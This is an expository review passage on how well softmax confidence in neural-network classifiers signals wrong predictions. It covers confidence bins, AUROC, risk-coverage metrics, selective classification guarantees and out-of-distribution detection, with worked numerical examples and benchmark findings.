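# Softmax confidence as an error signal: what confidence bins separate and what they miss

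## How softmax confidence is computed and how it sorts predictions

A neural-network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a film review, to one class from a fixed list and outputs its confidence in that class as a number between 0 and 1. Researchers use this number as a rough sign of whether the prediction is right, and deployed systems act on it. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, describe vision systems that accept confident predictions automatically and abstain on the rest. A common way to examine confidence is to sort predictions into ranges, or bins, and look at the predictions in each. What the bins can separate depends on how the network computes confidence and how the predictions are counted.

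### From logits to confidence

Earlier layers of the network turn an input $x$ into a vector of activations, the final-layer features $\phi(x)$. The last layer then takes a weighted sum of those features for every class:

$$z(x) = W\phi(x) + b$$

The entries of $z$ are the logits, raw scores that can take any value, positive or negative. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, for example, trained a small image classifier in which 512 features feed ten logits. The softmax function turns logits into positive numbers that sum to 1:

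$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax confidence is the largest softmax probability, $\max_k p_k$, which belongs to the predicted class. It is also called maximum softmax probability (MSP) or softmax response.

If three classes have logits (4, 2, 1), their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7. The probabilities are therefore about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the confidence is 0.84. Doubling every logit to (8, 4, 2) keeps the classes in the same order but raises the confidence to about 0.98.

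Dividing the formula through by its largest term shows why. The confidence in the first case is $1/(1 + e^{-2} + e^{-3})$, which depends only on the gaps between the top logit and the others. Adding 10 to every logit leaves these gaps unchanged, while doubling the logits doubles them. Doubling every entry of $W$ and $b$ would therefore raise a network's confidence without changing its predictions or errors. So a network's accuracy does not determine its level of confidence, and one has to check separately whether predictions made with 0.9 confidence are correct 90% of the time (calibration).

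Doubling the logits can also change which of two inputs has the higher confidence when there are three or more classes. Suppose one input has logits (2, 0, −10) and another has (2.5, 0, 0). Their confidences are 0.88 and 0.86. With all logits doubled, the confidences become 0.982 and 0.987, so the second input now ranks higher.

Entropy is a close relative that uses the whole distribution and not only its peak:

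$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and $\log K$ when $K$ classes share it equally. In the example above, it falls from 0.52 to 0.11 when the logits double, out of a possible 1.10. Entropy and softmax confidence are often nearly interchangeable for ranking errors. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Gogulapati found that confidence and entropy separated right from wrong predictions about equally well (AUROC, explained below, was 0.9230 for confidence and 0.9233 for entropy), though with a single training run. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tried the divergence of the softmax output from a uniform distribution, which equals $\log K$ minus the entropy, and got results that correlated highly with those from softmax confidence.

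### Correct, misclassified and out-of-distribution

Predictions fall into three groups. The first two are correct and wrong predictions on inputs from the same source as the training data, and inputs with wrong predictions are called misclassified. The third group is predictions on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source.

The term "different source" is vague. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition in earlier work and proposed one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Roughly, a second source is OOD if the training source assigns almost no probability wherever the second source assigns high probability. For example, a photograph of a car is OOD for a classifier of animals, and any answer the classifier gives will be wrong because "car" is not one of its classes.

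Researchers classify out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs as near or far by how much they resemble the training data. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other kinds of object as near, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery as far. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that resemblance is hard to judge, so they grouped its OOD test sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. The finding that near OOD inputs are harder to detect on ImageNet therefore follows partly from how the groups were defined.

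A source can also differ in appearance while the classes stay the same, as with blurred photographs, pictures taken at night, or scans from another hospital's machine. Researchers call this covariate shift, and they call the arrival of new classes semantic shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as separate ways a test set can shift. The difference matters when counting errors, because a network may well classify a blurred dog correctly but cannot classify a bicycle correctly if it has no bicycle class.

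Zhang and colleagues treat the blurred dog as in-distribution rather than OOD because a good classifier should recognise it. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues the opposite for severe changes, since some artefacts spoil an image so badly that the system should discard the prediction. Nobody has a universal rule for where that begins. Papers also differ in what they mean by "near" and "far" OOD. In *COOkeD* (2025), near inputs change only the classes, while far inputs change the appearance too. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) also uses the terms for different degrees of change in appearance alone.

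Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that if the aim is to catch a classifier's wrong answers, evaluations should label each prediction as right or wrong instead of labeling each input as an outlier or not. Their example is a classifier trained to tell apes from bears, which is then given an ape of an unfamiliar breed, a meerkat (near OOD) and a house number (far OOD). The unfamiliar ape is closer to the training data than the meerkat, but the classifier can still get it wrong, and the usual OOD benchmarks leave it out.

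Misclassification detection and failure detection are easy to confuse. Misclassification detection means telling correct from wrong predictions on in-distribution inputs only. Failure detection means telling correct predictions from all wrong ones, whatever the source of the error. Standard out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a different task. It counts a misclassified in-distribution input as "in", so it penalizes a score for giving that input low confidence, even though low confidence is desirable there. Jaeger and colleagues proposed removing misclassified inputs from such tests.

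### Ways of cutting the scale

Equal-width bins divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of the same length. Gogulapati uses fifteen bins, and *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) uses ten. The lowest bins may be empty because the largest of $K$ probabilities cannot be smaller than $1/K$, which is 0.5 for two classes. The upper bins get crowded. If a network's average confidence is 0.93, at least 65% of its predictions must lie above 0.8, in the top two of ten bins. There is also more than one way to assign a confidence to a bin. *Prompt-Based Abstention* uses the midpoint, which is 0.95 for the top bin, while others use the mean confidence of the predictions in the bin, which could be 0.99.

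Equal-count bins are made by sorting predictions by confidence and dividing the list into groups of the same size, so every bin holds enough predictions to average over. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) grouped predictions this way in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* when they compared the most confident 1% with the least confident 1%. But the bin boundaries depend on the test set. Adding a batch of low-confidence out-of-distribution inputs can move an ordinary prediction up a bin or two even though its confidence hasn't changed.

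The simplest scheme uses a single confidence threshold to sort predictions into two bins. It is also the one systems use to make decisions. In selective classification, a system answers when its confidence is above the threshold and abstains when it is below.

### A worked example with two bins

The counts in this table are invented. They describe a network that is 95% accurate on in-distribution inputs and also receives 200 OOD inputs from new classes.

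| Invented example | Correct | Misclassified | OOD | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-confidence bin | 855 | 15 | 40 | 910 |
| Low-confidence bin | 95 | 35 | 160 | 290 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 200 | 1,200 |

Of the 910 predictions in the high bin, 855 (94%) are correct. Without the OOD inputs, 98% would be correct. With 2,000 OOD inputs instead of 200, and the same fifth of them (now 400) landing in the high bin, 67% would be correct. Only the mix of inputs differs between these cases; the network and its output on each kind of input stay the same. The accuracy of predictions above the threshold therefore depends on the inputs as well as the network, and whoever deploys the network may have little idea how many of the inputs will be OOD.

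A bin's error rate is different from its share of all errors. The high-confidence bin holds 910 predictions, of which 55 are errors, so its error rate is 6%. Those 55 make up 22% of the 250 errors across all bins. If the number of OOD inputs is raised to 2,000, the bin's error rate rises to 33%, while its share of all errors falls only slightly, to 20%. Someone deciding whether to trust a confident prediction needs the error rate, and the share is useful for working out what proportion of errors a threshold would have let through.

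Comparisons between kinds of error can mislead in the same way. Most of the confident errors in the table (40 of 55) come from OOD inputs, but only because there are four times as many OOD inputs as misclassified ones. An OOD input is less likely to land in the high bin than a misclassified one (20% against 30%).

### Measures that do not depend on one threshold

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, compares the scores of two groups without fixing a threshold. As Hendrycks and Gimpel explain, it equals the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) states the convention that ties count as one half.

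With two bins, the AUROC can be calculated by hand. For a randomly drawn correct prediction and a randomly drawn misclassified one, the chance that the correct one is in the high bin and the other in the low bin is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The chance that they share a bin is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.63 + 0.17 = 0.80. For correct against OOD predictions it is 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85. For misclassified against OOD predictions it is 0.24 + 0.31 = 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. In this example, confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones fairly well but hardly distinguishes the two kinds of wrong prediction.

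AUROC ignores how common each group is, which is useful but can mislead. The AUROC for separating correct predictions from all wrong ones is 0.84 with 200 OOD inputs and 0.85 with 2,000, yet accuracy in the high-confidence bin falls from 94% to 67%. AUROC also ignores the classifier's accuracy. Jaeger and colleagues point out that some confidence scores require retraining the network, and that if the retrained network makes additional errors that are easy to spot, those errors can raise its AUROC even though the classifier is worse.

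The area under the precision-recall curve depends on how common the target group is. Precision is the share of flagged items that belong to the target group, and recall is the share of that group that is flagged. Hendrycks and Gimpel stress that a random score gets an area about equal to the target group's base rate, so the result depends heavily on which group is the target. In the invented table, leaving out the OOD inputs, the same confidences give an area (computed in steps, as average precision) of 0.98 when the target is correct predictions and 0.20 when it is errors. The 0.98 is only slightly better than the 0.95 that guessing would get. The area for errors can also mislead because, according to Jaeger and colleagues, it is typically highest at the start of training, when the network makes many errors.

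In selective classification, coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. For the 1,000 in-distribution inputs in the table, answering only in the high bin gives 87% coverage at a risk of 15/870, or 1.7%. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) formally counts every accepted OOD input as a failure, so including the 200 OOD inputs raises the risk to 6.0%. Coverage is then 76% if computed over all inputs, but still 87% if computed over in-distribution inputs only, as Li and colleagues do, so two papers can report different coverage for the same rule. A low risk is hard to interpret without the coverage, because a system can nearly always lower its risk by answering fewer inputs.

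Moving the threshold through every possible value traces a risk-coverage curve. Geifman and colleagues drew one for a network trained on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. The network misclassified about 29% of all inputs, but only about 6% of the half it was most confident about. The area under this curve, AURC, is the average selective risk. To compute it, we sort the $n$ predictions from most to least confident, take the error rate among the first $k$, and average over every $k$ from 1 to $n$. Lower values are better, and the in-distribution part of the invented table has an AURC of about 0.019, against 0.05 for a random ordering.

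AURC has several limitations. It mixes ranking quality with accuracy, and Shin and Kim warn that a more accurate network gets a lower AURC regardless of how it ranks its errors. It depends only on the order of the confidences. *ShadowTransfer* (2026) observes that two networks with identical orderings therefore get the same AURC, even if one assigns 0.99 to a correct answer and the other 0.55. AURC also weights all errors equally. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage even when one system's errors are more harmful.

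Excess AURC, or e-AURC, is an attempt to take accuracy out. It subtracts the AURC of a perfect ordering, one that places every error below every correct answer. For a network with error rate $r$, Geifman and colleagues approximate that best case by

$$r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$$

which came to about 0.048 for their CIFAR-100 network. They then used e-AURC to follow the ranking through training. Among the 5,000 most confident predictions it improved for a while and then deteriorated, so that the finished network ranked them worse than most of its own earlier versions had. Among the 5,000 least confident it kept improving to the end. Confidence may therefore be at its least informative inside the very bin where people rely on it most.

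The subtraction does not fully remove the effect of a network's error rate, however. A random ordering has an AURC equal to $r$, so its e-AURC is $-(1-r)\ln(1-r)$. That is 0.049 for a network with 5% errors and 0.243 for one with 29%. The scores differ by a factor of five although the ordering is equally worthless in both cases. Shin and Kim adopt e-AURC as comparable across networks of differing accuracy, which seems to warrant some caution. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, reach the same conclusion from earlier work.

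Their own proposal, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), changes the denominator. Selective risk divides the accepted errors by the accepted predictions. Generalized risk divides them by all predictions, including the rejected ones, and so gives the chance that an arbitrary input ends up as an error nobody caught. Averaged over all coverages, with $a$ for accuracy, it comes out as

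$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

The AUROC here measures how well confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones. The first term is the increase caused by ranking wrong predictions too high, and the second is the value a perfect ordering would give. For the in-distribution part of the invented table, the sum is 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.00125, or about 0.011, compared with 0.025 for a random ordering.

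AURC weights confident errors much more heavily than AUGRC does. In a list of 1,000 predictions ranked by confidence, an error at the very top adds about eleven times as much to AURC as an error in the middle. For AUGRC the ratio is about two. Traub and colleagues show that the heavier weighting can reverse a comparison between scoring methods. On CIFAR-10, one of the two methods they compared had better accuracy and AUROC but worse AURC. They attribute this to a handful of very confident errors on images that turned out to be ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Across thirteen scoring methods and six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets. Three of the researchers had themselves recommended AURC as the primary measure two years earlier, in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices*.

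AUGRC may not be the right choice everywhere. Confident errors are the ones that pass a confidence threshold, and if a system answers only the most confident tenth of its inputs, an average dominated by the other nine tenths is not useful for evaluating it. For such cases, Traub and colleagues suggest computing the area over only the relevant range of coverage. AUGRC also still combines accuracy with ranking, so an improvement may come from either. Like AURC, it doesn't measure whether predictions with a confidence of 0.9 are correct 90% of the time.

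These measures show how well confidence ranks predictions, but opinions differ on what confidence itself measures. One view is that low confidence is a usable, if imperfect, sign that a prediction is wrong. A second is that confidence measures how strongly the features favour one class over the others, not the chance of error, so it can be high even on an input that belongs to none of the classes. Li and colleagues defend a third view, that one score cannot do well at both rejecting unfamiliar inputs and catching mistakes on familiar ones, so confidence needs to be paired with a second score.

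## The case that low confidence is a usable warning of error

Defenders of softmax confidence claim only that wrong predictions tend to get lower confidence than correct ones, so sorting by confidence puts most errors near the bottom. They accept that a confidence of 0.9 often does not mean a 90% chance of being right. Gogulapati's CIFAR-10 network, for example, was overconfident on 1,000 images held out from training, with a mean confidence of 98.1% and an accuracy of 92.4%. But only eight of its 708 errors on 10,000 test images were among its 5,000 most confident predictions.

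A confidence score can be a poor estimate of the probability of being correct and still rank predictions well, because ranking uses only the order of the scores. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) compare two imaginary classifiers that always give the same answers. The chance $p$ that an answer is correct is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 for each input. The calibrated classifier reports $p$ as its confidence, while the overconfident one reports $0.9 + 0.1p$, so its confidence averages 95% although it is right half the time. In a simulation of 10,000 predictions, both classifiers had an AUROC of 0.82, because multiplying by 0.1 and adding 0.9 leaves the order unchanged.

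The example also shows how equal-width bins can hide a good ranking. Every prediction from the overconfident classifier lands in the 0.9 to 1.0 bin, and that bin is 50% accurate. Anyone who saw only this bin would think confidence was useless for finding errors. If the same predictions were split into ten equal-count bins, accuracy would rise from about 5% in the lowest bin to about 95% in the highest.

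A classifier can be well calibrated and still fail to rank its correct predictions above its wrong ones. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, imagine a stock-market classifier that is right 95% of the time and reports 0.95 for every prediction. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot be used to tell which 5% are wrong. Their second classifier is right only 40% of the time, but it reports 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. An investor who acted only on predictions with confidence above 0.5 would never act on a wrong one.

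### The 2016 baseline

The standard evidence for this view comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel, who asked whether confidence might separate correct predictions from wrong ones despite many anecdotes of networks being confidently wrong. They trained ordinary classifiers, split the test predictions into correct and wrong groups, and computed the AUROC for telling the groups apart by confidence. The method needs no extra training and no set of known errors to learn from.

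| Dataset | Test error | AUROC, correct against wrong | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.7% | 97% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 93% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 87% | 66% |

Hendrycks and Gimpel read the last column as proof that confidence is misleading when viewed in isolation. That seems right as a warning about single predictions. If a network's errors on digits average 86% confidence, then 86% confidence in one prediction is no reassurance. But the column doesn't establish that the networks were miscalibrated, because the stock-market classifier that always reports 0.95 is calibrated and also gives 0.95 to all its errors.

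The AUROC figures are high, but a system that flagged low-confidence predictions would still raise many false alarms. With errors as the target, the area under the precision-recall curve was 43% on CIFAR-10, compared with 5% for random flagging. Averaged over the possible thresholds, more than half of the flagged predictions were therefore correct. On MNIST, where errors are rarer, the area was 48%, compared with 1.7% for random flagging.

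Low confidence also signaled errors on text. For a simple classifier of film reviews as positive or negative, confidence separated correct predictions from errors with an AUROC of 82%. The figure was 89% to 91% for three classifiers that sorted documents by subject, and 96% for a network that labels each word of *Wall Street Journal* text with its part of speech. All of these results beat chance by a wide statistical margin.

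Hendrycks and Gimpel then tested out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Their paper describes the comparison group in one passage as all in-distribution test examples and in another as only the correctly classified ones. The base rates they report fit the second description, so the figures below compare correctly classified examples with OOD inputs.

| Training data | OOD inputs | AUROC | Mean confidence on OOD inputs |
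|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes (SUN) | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes (SUN) | 91% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88% | 77% |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
| MNIST | Typeface characters (notMNIST) | 85% | 92% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | Weblogs | 61% | 93% |

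The MNIST network gave random noise a mean confidence of 91%, higher than the 86% it gave to digits it misread. The AUROC for noise is still 90%, which is possible only because most correctly read digits get a confidence even closer to 1. A threshold could catch much of the noise, but it would have to be set very close to 1. A single bin from 0.9 to 1.0 would mix a lot of noise with the correct digits.

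The averages suggest that misclassified inputs would be hard to tell from OOD inputs by confidence, though these experiments do not compare the two directly. The MNIST network's average confidence is 86% on its errors and ranges from 83% to 92% across five kinds of OOD input. The CIFAR-100 network averages 66% on its errors, 56% on OOD scenes and 77% on OOD noise.

The 61% for weblogs is the weakest result, and Hendrycks and Gimpel note that these texts are unusually close to the training data. The test is also harsh for a score meant to warn of error, because it counts every word from a weblog as something to flag, even when the network labels the word correctly. Weblogs use the same parts of speech as the training data, so some of that 93% confidence may have been justified.

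### From a ranking to a rule for abstaining

A ranking becomes useful once a system can decide where to stop answering. The idea is older than deep learning. Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters and treated recognition as a statistical decision, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* gives the resulting rule: abstain when the expected cost of answering exceeds the cost of rejecting. Suppose an error costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing and a rejection costs $c$. If the predicted class has probability $p$ of being right, answering has an expected cost of $1 - p$, so the system should abstain when

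$$p < 1 - c$$

With a rejection cost of 0.1, it should answer only at probabilities of 0.9 or more.

Chow's rule needs true probabilities, which softmax confidence often does not provide. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The overconfident classifier from the simulation has a confidence of at least 0.9 on every input, so with a rejection penalty of 0.1 it would answer everything and get half of it wrong.

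Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, found a way to use confidence without treating it as a probability. Their method also avoids having to price mistakes, which is hard when the decision is, say, whether an autopilot should hand control back to a driver. The user instead chooses a maximum error rate $r^*$ among accepted predictions and a small probability $\delta$ that the guarantee may fail. The algorithm then looks for a threshold using $n$ labelled examples that played no part in training the network:

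1. Sort the examples by confidence and try a threshold in the middle.
2. Count the accepted examples, $m$, and the errors among them, $k$.
3. Compute an upper bound $b$ on the true error rate among accepted predictions.
4. If $b$ is below $r^*$, lower the threshold to accept more. Otherwise raise it. Repeat, halving the range each time.

The bound is the solution of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{m}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{m-j} = \delta'$$

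The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ errors or fewer if the true error rate were $b$. If the true rate were above $b$, that probability would be even lower than $\delta'$. The search takes about $\log_2 n$ steps, and Geifman and El-Yaniv set $\delta'$ to $\delta$ divided by the number of steps so that the chance that any of the bounds fails is at most $\delta$.

This guarantee holds for any score, even one that ranks predictions at random. Such a score would leave the same error rate at every threshold, so the algorithm could not certify a target below that rate. How well the score ranks predictions therefore determines how many inputs the system can answer at a given target error rate.

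Softmax confidence did well at selecting inputs that a network would classify correctly. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained a CIFAR-10 network with 93.5% accuracy and set a target of at most 1% error on accepted inputs, with $\delta$, the allowed probability of missing that target, set to 0.001. The resulting confidence threshold accepted 78.6% of a separate test set, and the network misclassified 0.92% of those inputs. Coverage was lower on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, 21% of inputs were accepted at a 2% error target and 60% at a 10% target. On ImageNet, the figures for ResNet-50 were 26% and 65%.

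They also tried Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with randomly chosen units switched off and treats disagreement between the runs as uncertainty. It did about as well as softmax confidence on the two CIFAR datasets but clearly worse on ImageNet. With 60% of the ImageNet inputs answered, the error rate was 10% using softmax confidence and more than 20% using dropout.

Geifman and El-Yaniv knew of no rigorous explanation for why softmax confidence ranks errors so well, but they offered an observation from MNIST. Units that responded strongly to correctly classified eights responded much less, on average, to other digits that a network had misclassified as eights. The response was weaker across many units, which suggests that the misclassified digits lacked many of the patterns the network had learned for eights.

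### A guarantee worked through with 1,000 images

Gogulapati used the same kind of bound, called a Clopper-Pearson bound, in the ShiftGuard experiment. Gogulapati fixed 315 candidate rules in advance instead of searching for a threshold. The rules covered 21 thresholds for each of five scores, at three sizes of calibration set. For all 315 bounds to hold together with 95% probability, each may fail with probability $0.05/315$, or about 1 in 6,300.

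The target error rate was 5%. With 1,000 calibration images, the chosen entropy threshold accepted 846, and 15 of those (1.8%) were wrong. Putting $m = 846$, $k = 15$ and $\delta' = 0.05/315$ into the formula gives a bound of 4.03%, so the rule met the target. On the 10,000 test images, it accepted 84.82% and got 2.05% of those wrong. Softmax confidence gave almost the same result, accepting 84.80% with an error rate of 2.06%.

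The gap between 1.8% and 4.03% comes from requiring 95% assurance for many rules at once. If Gogulapati had tested a single rule with the same assurance, the bound would have been about 2.7%, so more than half of the gap comes from covering so many rules. The same requirement reduces how many images a rule can answer when the calibration set is small. Even a rule with no errors has to accept 171 calibration images before its bound falls to 5%. With 250 calibration images, the entropy rule could meet the target with the required assurance while answering about 71% of the test set, compared with 85% when it had 1,000.

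The guarantee assumes that future images come from the same source as the calibration images, and Gogulapati tested only such images. If 1,000 photographs of unfamiliar objects were added to the 10,000 test images and the rule accepted half of them, 674 of the 8,982 accepted predictions would be wrong. That is 7.5%, well above the target. The experiment also used a single training run of one network on one dataset.

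Gogulapati mainly asked whether a second signal would help, namely the distance between an image's final-layer features and the average features of its predicted class. Misclassified images tended to lie further from that average. But combining distance with confidence and entropy lowered the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.88, and distance alone scored 0.82.

Adding distance worsened the ranking mostly among the confident predictions. The 5,000 predictions that the combined score ranked as most reliable contained 34 errors, compared with eight when the score used only confidence and entropy. Among the top 9,000, the counts were nearly equal, at 286 with distance and 282 without. Gogulapati suggests a possible reason but did not test it. Most confidences are close to 1, where tiny differences may still help identify errors, and noise in the distance could easily reorder the predictions.

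Resampling the test images showed that the drop was too large to be explained by the choice of test images, though another training run might give a different result. The distance measure was also crude, because it ignored correlations between features. The result is therefore weak evidence against distance scores in general, but it is a reason to check whether a second score helps before adding it.

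### Other kinds of failure and other networks

Bernhardt and colleagues tested whether more elaborate scores do better than softmax confidence on medical images, where a missed error can harm a patient. They compared nine scores on six datasets: microscope images of colon tissue and kidney cells, abdominal CT slices, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of the retina. Some of the scores required several trained networks or repeated runs on each image. None consistently beat softmax confidence at telling correct from wrong predictions. Bernhardt and colleagues still concluded that detecting such errors was far from solved.

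Their tests covered only familiar kinds of image. Jaeger and colleagues argued that a fair comparison has to include every source of failure, because a deployed classifier could meet any of them. Earlier studies had usually tested misclassification or OOD detection alone, so a method that did very well at one could still fail at the other. Jaeger and colleagues therefore built FD-Shifts, a benchmark that tests the same scores on ordinary test images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes, and entirely new classes.

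Softmax confidence was the best score or close to it on every kind of shift except new classes. Methods designed for OOD detection could beat it on new classes but lost their advantage on the other failures, and no alternative was better across the whole range. Shin and Kim's comparison of twenty detectors also addresses whether adding a second score can improve detection of new classes without making detection of the other failures worse.

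Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can make softmax confidence look worse than it is. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a confidence very close to 1 becomes exactly 1. With two classes, this happens once the top logit leads by about 17 for 32-bit numbers, or about 8 for 16-bit numbers. Predictions that round to 1 can no longer be ranked against each other, even though their logits still differ. Computing the softmax at higher precision can recover much of the lost ranking.

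The quality of the ranking also varies between networks. Galil and colleagues measured it for 523 publicly available ImageNet classifiers, using only in-distribution images. The best AUROC was 88.5%, from a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. One vision transformer could reach 99% accuracy on 47% of the images. EfficientNet-V2-XL could not reach even 95% accuracy, however high the confidence threshold, because errors remained among its most confident predictions. Yet it was more accurate overall than some transformers that ranked their errors better.

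Architecture alone does not explain these differences. Vision transformers trained with other recipes did not share the advantage, and Galil and colleagues could not identify what the successful recipes had in common. Distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another network's outputs, was the most reliable way to raise the AUROC. It usually helped even when the imitated network ranked its own errors worse.

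Temperature scaling, a common way to improve calibration, divides all the logits by one constant. This preserves the order of the confidences when there are two classes, but can change it when there are three or more, as in the earlier example of doubled logits. Bernhardt and colleagues' claim that temperature scaling cannot affect error detection because it leaves the ranking unchanged therefore holds for their two-class tasks but not in general. The number of classes explains the conflict with Galil and colleagues, who found that temperature scaling usually improved the AUROC.

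Networks whose ranking improved tended to be those whose logits the procedure had enlarged. Where it shrank the logits, which is the usual remedy for overconfidence, the ranking more often got worse, so correcting the probabilities can make low confidence a less reliable warning of error.

A more recent benchmark, first released in November 2025, examines how the best score changes with the network and the kind of input. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) compares a convolutional network trained from scratch with a vision transformer pretrained on a large image collection and then adapted to each task, using four datasets of small images with 10 to 200 classes. It reports groups of scores whose results were statistically indistinguishable from the best.

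For misclassified inputs, softmax confidence and close relatives such as entropy were in the top group for both networks. The picture changed for OOD inputs:

| Input | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | Softmax confidence and relatives | Softmax confidence and relatives |
| Near OOD | Scores from raw logits, or from similar training examples | Scores from gradients, or from reconstructing the features |
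| Mid and far OOD | Scores from distances and angles between features | Scores from gradients, or from reconstructing the features |

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the difference to how each network arranges its final-layer features. In the convolutional network, the features of each class often clustered tightly around their average, especially when there were many classes. An unfamiliar input was then likely to fall between clusters, where a distance or an angle could reveal it. The transformer kept more of the structure from its earlier training and had looser clusters, so the distance to a class average was less informative. This explanation fits the rankings, but with only two networks it is hard to separate the effects of architecture and earlier training.

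Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the best combination of training method and score did better without Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10, but better with it on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Galil and colleagues had earlier found that dropout consistently made the ranking worse on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The apparent conflict may come from the metrics. Galil and colleagues compared rankings by AUROC, while Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used AUGRC, which also rewards accuracy, and averaging many dropout runs may have made the classifier more accurate.

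Studies of medical images show a similar split between ordinary errors and unfamiliar inputs. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe a 2023 comparison by Bungert and colleagues on four biomedical datasets, in which no advanced score consistently beat softmax confidence under realistic changes such as image noise or a different scanner. They also describe a 2025 benchmark by Gutbrod and colleagues of 24 OOD detection methods on medical images, in which scores taken from a network's features beat those taken from its probabilities in most cases.

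## The case that confidence measures something other than error

Critics of softmax confidence mostly accept that wrong predictions tend to get lower confidence than correct ones, but they object to treating confidence as a measure of error. Softmax confidence is high when one of the classes the network was trained on scores well above the rest. A user usually wants to know whether the prediction is right, or whether the input is of a kind the network can classify at all. On this view, confidence helps identify an error only when the top classes have similar scores.

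### What the softmax discards

Softmax probabilities must sum to 1, so a classifier of cats and dogs cannot give both classes a high probability, or both a low one. Suppose it gives one photograph logits of (5, 5) and another logits of (0, 0). Both photographs get a confidence of 0.5 because the gap between the logits is zero in each case. If a high logit means strong evidence for a class, the first photograph may show both a cat and a dog, while the second shows neither.

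*A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024) describes a network that classifies images as cat or dog. Shown both animals together, the network might detect each clearly and give each a probability of 0.9 if the two didn't have to sum to 1. Softmax makes them sum to 1, so each gets 0.5. Shown a cactus, the network must still divide the whole probability between cat and dog, and in the paper's example one of them gets 0.85. Anyone who looked only at confidence would trust the label on the cactus more than a label of cat or dog on the first image.

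A trained network supplies a less tidy example. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, picked out two CIFAR-100 images that a network classified with confidences of 1.0 and 0.998. The second prediction was wrong, and the true class came only 27th in the network's ranking. The two images differed far more in the quantity

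$$\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

which reflects the overall level of the logits and which softmax divides out. (Researchers call its negative the energy.) It was 32.49 for the correct prediction and 14.08 for the wrong one. But the wrong prediction also had the lower confidence, so the pair is no evidence that confidence ranks errors badly. It shows how small a difference in confidence can separate a right answer from a wrong one.

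The sum-to-one argument also assumes that the level of the logits means something. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding 5 to both logits would leave it unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't train a network to give (5, 5) to a photograph of both animals and (0, 0) to a cactus. Networks may do so anyway, but only experiments can show whether the level that softmax discards is useful.

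### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar ones

These examples reflect a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, for instance where classes overlap. A handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 could reasonably have either label, and more training data will not change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. It is high for inputs unlike any in the training set and falls when similar inputs are added.

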